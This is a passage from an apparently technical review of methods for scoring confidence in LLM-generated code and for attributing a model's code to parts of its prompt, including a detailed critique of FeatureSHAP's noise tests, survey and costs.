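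Gros and Devanbu found that the minimum was better calibrated than an average before rescaling but essentially no different afterwards. Lin and colleagues compared rescaled scores and found the minimum best. The results may differ because one study scored lines of new code and the other scored whole revisions.

The classifiers in the last two rows are a kind of surrogate. An open model reads GPT-4o's code, and a small added network learns from the open model's internal representations to predict which tokens the repairs changed. From GPT-4o, the method needs only the output text, and it worked even when the open model was far too small to solve most of the problems itself. But it does need labelled examples similar to the code being scored. Classifiers trained on three collections of problems and tested on a fourth had rescaled skill scores of 0.08 or lower on GPT-4o's lines.

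### What remains with text-only access

A developer without access to token probabilities can still ask the model to rate its confidence, or run the same prompt several times and check whether the answers agree. Gros and Devanbu tested both methods on individual lines of code. To test the first, they showed the model its own code, let it reason, and then asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every line. GPT-4o returned a usable list of scores 96% of the time.

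The agreement measure compares one program generated at temperature 0 with five more generated at 0.8. A token that appears in three of the five gets a confidence of 60%, and a line's confidence is the average of its tokens' confidences. On models that don't accept a custom temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra, a developer would have to use whatever variation the default setting produces.

Which method works better depends heavily on the kind of code. The table shows rescaled skill scores for GPT-4o's lines. The first three collections contain short, self-contained problems, and RepoCod contains functions from real GitHub projects.

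| Problems | GPT-4o's success rate | Stated confidence | Agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85% | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MBPP+ | 77% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| RepoCod | 24% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Stated confidence works impressively well on HumanEval+, though that result comes from only 24 faulty programs. On real project code, where a developer would most want help, it is almost worthless, and agreement works much better. Both text-only methods beat token probability overall, so losing logprobs matters less here than it might seem, at least for finding lines that need fixing.

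Comparing programs as text has the same weakness here as in FeatureSHAP, because two correct programs can look quite different and every difference counts as uncertainty. This may be why agreement did badly on HumanEval+, where most of the programs were correct. Its skill score there was −2.55 before rescaling.

Running several generated programs on the same input can reveal errors even when their code looks similar. Suppose a developer generates five versions of a function that returns the vowels in a word and calls each on "Apple". If three return only "e" and two return "a" and "e", the developer can tell that something is wrong or that the prompt is unclear, without knowing the right answer. But all five would agree on lowercase "apple", so that input wouldn't expose the problem. And if all five share the bug, they will agree on "Apple" too, and their agreement will be misleading. *Incoherence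 as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, by Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, proposes a measure called incoherence for estimating how likely a program is to be wrong without a correct implementation or a formal specification to compare it with.

Gros and Devanbu tested GPT-4o in 2025, when it was already behind the frontier, and it does not generate hidden reasoning before it answers. The results from Campos and colleagues are more relevant to reasoning models, but that study used models with open weights, so it could average token probabilities over the whole output including the reasoning, over the code alone, or over the last tokens only. A user of a closed reasoning model can average over the code alone at most, and cannot do even that on the newest OpenAI models. Neither study measured a closed reasoning model. Training may also matter, because Lin and colleagues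 cite research in which extensive training after pretraining often made calibration worse.

### The labelled data an outsider needs

Every text-only score for GPT-4o in these tests was worse than the base rate when averaged over all the problems, until the researchers rescaled it. An outsider who wants usable confidence scores therefore needs examples of the model's code with known results. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so the number of examples needed is manageable. Spiess and colleagues found that rescaling could need more than 64 labelled outputs to beat the base rate, and that results kept improving into the hundreds.

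Checking the result also takes data. If a perfectly calibrated model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 programs, usually between about 84 and 96 will pass. With only 20 programs at that level, a developer could hardly tell a true pass rate of 90% from one of 75%.

The examples used to fit the scaling have to come from the same kind of work it will be used on. When Spiess and colleagues fitted it on one of two sets of short functions and used it on the other, the average skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. Fitting it on line completions and using it on functions lowered the score from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than having no confidence score. A team therefore can't assume that a calibration fitted on a public benchmark will work on its own code.

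Calibrating groups separately takes more examples. If each of five programming languages needed its own scaling, with at least 64 examples each, the total would be at least 320. One method that Campos and colleagues tested needs fewer examples because it adds only a single correction for each group to the model's score. Calibrating lines or tokens takes more work per example, because somebody has to find a minimal repair for each failing program. Gros and Devanbu used 1,368 programs, including 546 repaired failures, to train and test the classifiers on GPT-4o's code.

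The easiest way to get labels is to use code the team already has tests for. The developer gives the model the task without the tests, then runs the tests on the model's code. Spiess and colleagues also suggest logging completions during normal work and recording whether they pass or whether users accept them. Acceptance is the weaker label because a buggy completion counts as a success if the programmer trusts it and accepts it.

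Labelled examples can also go into the prompt. GPT-3.5 judged its own line completions after seeing five earlier ones with their results. Choosing the five at random did not help, but choosing those most similar to the new task raised the skill score from −0.15 to 0.08, and to 0.15 with rescaling. This method uses the probability the model assigns to "True", so it requires an interface that returns probabilities.

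Each of these calibrations is specific to one model, one prompt format and one way of computing the score. If the provider replaces the model, the old calibration may no longer fit, and the developer has to collect and label new outputs before relying on the scores again.

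## Whether perturbation scores reflect the model's behaviour

Attributions that compare outputs are based on runs of the closed model itself, but they can still be wrong about what influenced its code. They are hard to check because nobody knows the true influences. Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding to prompts some text that did not change the output, then measuring how much credit FeatureSHAP gave that text.

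### The noise tests

The evaluation covers code generation, using the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, and code summarisation, using 846 Python functions from a collection called CodeSearchNet. The models are GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, and three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, all with greedy decoding. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and keep the output.
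2. Insert an irrelevant feature at a random position and run the model again. The new feature is about as long as the others.
3. Discard the case unless the two outputs are exactly the same.
4. Compute attributions for the prompt with the irrelevant feature and record that feature's share of the total, which should be zero.

In one version, the irrelevant feature is a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. In a harder version, it comes from another prompt in the same benchmark, so a task about strings might include an instruction to implement binary search.

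Vitale and colleagues' 2025 preprint compared FeatureSHAP with random scores and with scores that a language model assigned. The journal version adds TokenSHAP, for which the researchers summed the token scores within each feature. The table shows the mean share each method gave the irrelevant feature.

| Model and task | Source of the noise | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
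|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, writing code | Nonsense | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | Not tested | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, writing code | Other prompts | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, summarising | Nonsense | 217 | 0.034 | 0.097 | Not tested | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, summarising | Other prompts | 148 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writing code | Nonsense | 341 | 0.010 | 0.054 | Not tested | 0.167 |
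| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writing code | Other prompts | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |

FeatureSHAP did better than TokenSHAP and random scores for every model and task. Random scores are easy to beat because they give each of *n* features an average share of 1/*n*. FeatureSHAP's results were closer to GPT-5-mini's. On code by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-mini had the lower mean, but the difference was not statistically significant.

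The two methods make different kinds of error. FeatureSHAP's median score for the noise was zero throughout, so its mean comes from a minority of cases. Of the 54 cases with noise from other prompts, at most 27 scored above zero, and those must have averaged at least 0.05. GPT-5-mini more often gave the noise a small share, typically 0.01 or 0.02.

Vitale and colleagues object that GPT-5-mini can identify the noise from the prompt alone, because an instruction about binary search looks out of place in a task about strings. This is a good reason not to treat GPT-5-mini's scores as measurements of influence, but it also means that the test can't distinguish a method that measures influence from one that only recognises out-of-place text.

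The test also covers only irrelevant features, so a method that always credited only the longest requirement would do well on it. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient, and say they tested only noise because they could not be certain what the original features contributed. Planting an instruction with a visible effect, such as "Name the function `vw7`", would test whether a method also credits relevant features. If the model uses that name only when the instruction is present, scoring the instruction zero is wrong.

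### Why the filter nearly guarantees a zero

If FeatureSHAP's scores come from leave-one-out runs, step 3 largely determines the result in advance. To score the zebra sentence, FeatureSHAP deletes it, which restores the original prompt. The researchers kept the case only because the original and noisy prompts gave the same output. The comparator therefore receives two identical programs, so the similarity is 1 and the leave-one-out score is zero.

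TokenSHAP's averages give the same result when the sampling ratio is 0. Suppose the vowel prompt contains the task, the case rule and the zebra sentence, and deleting each in turn gives these invented similarities:

| Deleted feature | Similarity to the original code | Leave-one-out score | TokenSHAP's difference | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 64% |
| Case rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 36% |
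| Zebra sentence | 1 | 0 | −0.70 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the software adds the same amount to every score to bring the lowest to zero, then divides each score by the total. Since no similarity can exceed 1, the noise always has the lowest score or ties for it, so its share is zero unless every feature ties.

The published means are slightly above zero, so something else must have contributed. The model may have given different outputs to identical requests, which can happen on a commercial interface even with greedy decoding. GPT-4.1-nano had the highest FeatureSHAP mean of the four models in three of the four combinations of task and noise, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

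The filter also favours FeatureSHAP over TokenSHAP. TokenSHAP deletes one token at a time, so it runs prompts that contain most, but not all, of the zebra sentence, and the filter does not test whether those fragments change the output. Random variation is also a bigger problem for TokenSHAP, because deleting one token usually has a smaller effect than deleting a whole requirement.

Exact Shapley values would make the test more informative, because they also depend on prompts with several features missing. Suppose the zebra sentence matters only when the case rule is absent. With the task alone, the similarity is 0.8, but with the task and the zebra sentence it is 0.5, perhaps because the model writes a function about animal names. The zebra sentence's Shapley value is then

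$$\phi_{\text{zebra}} = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5 - 0.8) = -0.05$$

However, this score is not an error, because the sentence did change the output for one of the subsets that the Shapley value averages over. If adding a sentence doesn't change the output for the full prompt, its leave-one-out score should be zero, but its Shapley value need not be. A fair noise test for Shapley values would also have to check that the added sentence doesn't change the output for a sample of partial prompts.

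### Which calculation produced the scores

The paper contains evidence for both readings. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0 but excluded prompts with more than 12 features to keep calculating "exact attribution scores" manageable. This limit removed about 13% of the BigCodeBench samples and 6% of the CodeSearchNet samples. They later tell toolmakers that a low sampling ratio gave competitive quality in their experiments.

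The paper's cost study used an average of seven altered prompts per explanation for code generation. An exact calculation for seven features needs 128 subsets, so the cost figures almost certainly come from leave-one-out runs. The noise scores probably do too, but the paper does not make this clear, and readers would need to check the released code.

The pseudocode in the TokenSHAP paper adds to the confusion. Horovicz and Goldshmidt set the number of sampled prompts to the smaller of *n* and a share of all subsets, then subtract *n* to get the number of extra prompts. The result is never above zero, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would never go beyond single deletions. This is probably a misprint, since their experiments compare different sampling ratios.

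Those experiments used cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of two sets of scores, to measure how close the estimates were to the full calculation. Accuracy stayed fairly stable even at a ratio of 0, as long as the single deletions were included. But cosine similarity can be high even when two explanations differ in an important way. In the earlier vowel example with a sorting rule, a ratio of 0 gave shares of 86%, 14% and 0%, while the Shapley values were 68%, 18% and 13%. Their cosine similarity is about 0.98, although the first set gives the sorting rule no credit.

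### The cases the filter removed

The 127 cases kept for GPT-4.1-nano in the nonsense test are 11% of BigCodeBench, and the 54 cases in the harder test are 5%. The 12-feature limit accounts for only a small part of the loss. In well over four fifths of the remaining prompts, the program changed by at least one character after the researchers added a nonsensical sentence.

Part of this may be chance variation between runs, which one could measure by running the original prompts twice. The rest would mean that irrelevant sentences often affect a program's wording. In those cases, a faithful explanation should attribute some of the output to the zebra sentence, and a developer might want to know about that effect.

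The filter therefore selects prompts for which the model's output is unusually stable, which may be mostly short or familiar tasks. A low noise score on these prompts is weak evidence of how FeatureSHAP performs when outputs vary and real influence is harder to separate from chance.

### Whether the features themselves are stable

FeatureSHAP uses a language model to divide prose prompts into features, so two explanations of the same prompt can have different features. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each BigCodeBench prompt. On average, the most common division of a prompt appeared in 86% of runs, and for at least half of the prompts all ten divisions were the same. For the least stable prompt, the most common division appeared in two of the ten runs.

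One of the researchers also divided 400 prompts by hand, and the team compared these divisions with the splitter's using a measure called Pk. Pk is how often the two divisions differ on whether two positions a fixed distance apart belong to the same feature. The splitter's error was 0.121, compared with 0.259 for a simple rule that divides the text at sentence boundaries. On a stricter measure, which also penalises the wrong number of boundaries, the errors were 0.128 and 0.281.

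These are good results, but the reference reflects the judgement of one person, who was on the team that built the tool. The researchers acknowledge that other people might reasonably divide the prompts differently.

The division can change the scores. In the earlier vowel example, the case rule and the sorting rule had leave-one-out scores of 0.3 and 0.2. If the splitter joins them into one feature, that feature's score is 0.4, not their sum of 0.5. The Shapley value of the task also rises from 0.683 to 0.7, although the prompt and the model's behaviour have not changed. A developer comparing explanations before and after editing a prompt should therefore save the division and reuse it for the unchanged parts.

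### What the survey measured

Vitale and colleagues showed FeatureSHAP's explanations to 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry. Each participant saw three programs and three summaries generated by GPT-4.1-nano, with the prompt or source code highlighted according to its attribution scores.

Participants rated the highlighting for faithfulness (whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output) and usefulness (whether it would help them understand, check, and accept or reject the output). The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both measures on both tasks, though one code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

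The faithfulness ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. Participants could see the input and the output, but they could not tell what the model would have written without a particular requirement. They might have given similar ratings if FeatureSHAP had highlighted the sentences that looked most important without running the model.

The paper concludes from the usefulness ratings that the explanations help people make more informed decisions, but the survey did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved. It had no comparison group without explanations, and the researchers were not interested in whether the outputs were correct. A better test would give developers a mixture of working and faulty programs, with real highlights, shuffled highlights or none, and count how often they accepted the working ones.

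Some participants' comments suggest that highlights could make decisions worse. One worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but overlooked the others. Another said the highlighting helped show whether the model had dealt with every requirement. An attribution cannot establish this, because a requirement can influence a program that still fails to meet it. Vitale and colleagues reply that the explanations should support a developer's judgement, not replace it.

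### Deletion makes prompts unnatural

Deleting parts of a prompt produces unusual prompts, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it behaves in normal use. Vitale and colleagues reply that all perturbation methods share this problem, which is true but doesn't make the scores more reliable.

Exact Shapley values depend more on unusual prompts than leave-one-out scores do. With eight features, a leave-one-out prompt keeps seven. The Shapley formula compares prompts with and without the scored feature while keeping anywhere from none to seven of the others, and it gives each of those numbers equal total weight. Much of the score therefore depends on prompts with most of the request missing. Using more subsets improves the estimate of the Shapley value but makes it depend more on unusual prompts.

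FeatureSHAP's design allows replacement instead of deletion. For program repair, Vitale and colleagues suggest replacing a statement with an equivalent version or replacing the faulty statement with a possible fix, so the code remains valid. They have not tested this. Replacement also changes what the score measures, because swapping in an equivalent statement measures how much the wording matters, while swapping in a fix measures the effect of the bug.

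When a model summarises code, a developer can at least discard altered versions that no longer parse. But a function can parse and still not make sense, for example because it uses a variable that it never defines.

### The comparator's judgement

CodeBLEU can misjudge whether two programs behave the same way. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that another comparator might produce different attributions, but they did not test any, saying this would require rerunning the whole process.

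Trying another comparator should not require new calls to the model if the outputs have been saved. The comparator does not affect what the model writes, so the same programs can be rescored using test results, syntax alone or agreement on a set of inputs. At seven altered prompts per task, all of BigCodeBench would produce about 8,000 programs to rescore.

The noise tests provide almost no evidence about CodeBLEU. If the scores came from leave-one-out runs, the noise's score depends on comparing two identical programs, which any sensible comparator would give a similarity of 1. The irrelevant feature would therefore rank last even if the comparator scored every other pair wrongly.

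Comparators might not rank features in the same order as probabilities do. Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated their MExGen framework on summarisation and question answering, using automated tests and human judgements. They report that its explanations could be more faithful than the alternatives, including the models' own explanations of their output. This supports using perturbation to explain prose output, but agreement between comparators and probabilities on summaries might not carry over to code, where changing one character can break a program.

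One can use an open code model to check whether perturbation scores reflect its behaviour. For each altered prompt, the model gives a probability for the original program and also generates a new program for the comparator. One can then compute one set of attributions from the probabilities and another from the comparator, and compare their rankings. If the rankings agree closely, that would be a reason to trust the comparator on similar tasks, though a closed model might behave differently.

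### Related features and shared credit

Parts of a program often repeat the same information. A function called `sorted_vowels` might have a comment saying that it returns sorted vowels and a last line that calls `sorted`. A model could use the name, the comment or the call to predict that the result is sorted. Vitale and colleagues warn that Shapley values may divide credit among such features misleadingly.

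Suppose any one of these three features is enough to raise the summary's similarity to the original by 0.6, and a fourth, unrelated feature always raises it by 0.3. These are the scores:

| Feature | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | 0 | 0.2 |
| Comment | 0 | 0.2 |
| Last line | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated feature | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both measures rank the unrelated feature first, although the fact that the result is sorted has twice as much influence. Both calculations are correct, but they score individual features rather than the facts those features express. Treating the three related features as one would give the fact a score of 0.6.

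This also affects Vitale and colleagues' suggestion that developers can shorten prompts by removing features with little impact, saving money while keeping the model's accuracy. With leave-one-out scores, a developer might delete all three features that scored zero and lose the information completely. It is safer to delete one feature at a time and recompute the scores after each deletion.

The noise tests can't detect this problem, because the text the researchers added was unrelated to the task. Vitale and colleagues plan to estimate interactions between features, which would show whether a comment matters by itself or only together with the function's declaration.

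### What random outputs do to Shapley values

The Shapley value's useful mathematical properties depend on each subset having one fixed value. Naudot and colleagues examine which implementation choices preserve these properties for language models. They describe the choices as trade-offs, partly because the Shapley calculation and the model runs both take a lot of computation. Storing each output ensures that the scores add up to the right total, but chance still affects the scores.

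If the zebra sentence has no effect on the model in any context, its Shapley value should be zero. But the explainer runs the model separately on the prompts with and without the sentence, so the outputs may differ by chance and give the sentence a non-zero score. For the same reason, two requirements that contribute equally on average can get different scores. Storing the outputs makes the scores repeatable but doesn't remove these chance differences.

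The size of this error is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Suppose the similarity for each subset varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, and *w_S* is the weight of subset *S* in the Shapley formula. The variance of a feature's Shapley value is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i) = 2\sigma^2 \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S^2$$

With eight features, the Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.28σ, compared with 1.41σ for a leave-one-out score. It is less noisy because it averages over many outputs, but it takes 256 runs, while leave-one-out takes 9. Repeating each leave-one-out prompt 28 times would take 252 runs and reduce the score's standard deviation to about 0.27σ.

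The two methods are therefore about equally noisy in this example for the same number of runs. A developer can choose between them based on whether they want the effect of one deletion or an average over many combinations.

When outputs vary between runs, a single leave-one-out comparison can also make an irrelevant sentence look influential. If two runs of the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.9, an irrelevant sentence will appear to have an influence of 0.1 on average. The explainer should therefore also rerun the full prompt to measure this variation, as Rauba and colleagues' method does.

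### Costs, long prompts and coding agents

Vitale and colleagues measured costs on 400 samples from each benchmark. These are the averages for GPT-4.1-nano, except that the numbers of altered prompts cover all the models:

| Measure | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts, writing code | About 7 | About 142 |
| Altered prompts, summarising | About 5 | More than 120 |
| Time, writing code | About 15 seconds | About 51 seconds |
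| Cost, writing code | About $0.002 | About $0.015 |
| Cost, summarising | Less than $0.0002 | About $0.005 |

For code generation, TokenSHAP used about 20 times as many altered prompts as FeatureSHAP but cost about 8 times as much. If each run costs the same for both methods, the GPT-4.1-nano runs account for less than half of FeatureSHAP's cost. The rest would be the cost of using GPT-4.1 mini to divide the prompt. Summarisation avoids that cost because it uses an ordinary parser instead.

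Exact Shapley values would also be affordable here, at about a hundredth of a cent per run. A prompt with seven features would cost about 1.5 cents, and one with twelve about 43 cents. Repeating the nonsense test with exact values for GPT-4.1-nano's 127 cases would cost at most about $55, even if every prompt had twelve features. The cost would be much higher for a model with higher prices or longer outputs.

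Long prompts are a problem even when the model is inexpensive to run. With 60 features, leave-one-out takes 61 runs, while exact Shapley values would take more than 10¹⁸. A long prompt is also more likely to repeat a requirement, which makes leave-one-out scores unreliable. FeatureSHAP's noise tests used at most 12 features, and its benchmarks consist of single Python functions, so they provide little evidence about prompts that include a large part of a project.

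Vitale and colleagues did not apply FeatureSHAP to any model that generates hidden reasoning before answering. Such models repeat their reasoning for every altered prompt, which makes each run slower and more expensive. Some of the newest ones also do not let users lower the temperature. Outputs from these models would probably rarely match exactly, so the noise filter would leave few cases to test.

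Perturbation explanations can become prohibitively expensive for coding agents. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 20 minutes and $2 to complete a task described by ten requirements. One leave-one-out explanation would take 11 runs, cost $22 and last nearly four hours with the runs done one after another. Running each prompt five times to account for chance would cost $110, and exact Shapley values would cost more than $2,000.

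Each run would also have to start from an identical copy of the project, without access to services where repeating an action could cause harm. Even then, deleting a requirement might lead the agent to open a different file first, which could change everything it does afterwards. The comparator would record a large difference without showing which decision the requirement had influenced.

Explaining one decision at a time takes less computation. The developer can keep the history up to a particular action, delete a requirement or a retrieved file from it, and ask the model only for the next action. Testing ten features would then take 11 model calls instead of 11 complete tasks. This works only if the developer can see and edit the history. It explains why the agent took that step given the history, but not how the deleted item affected earlier steps.
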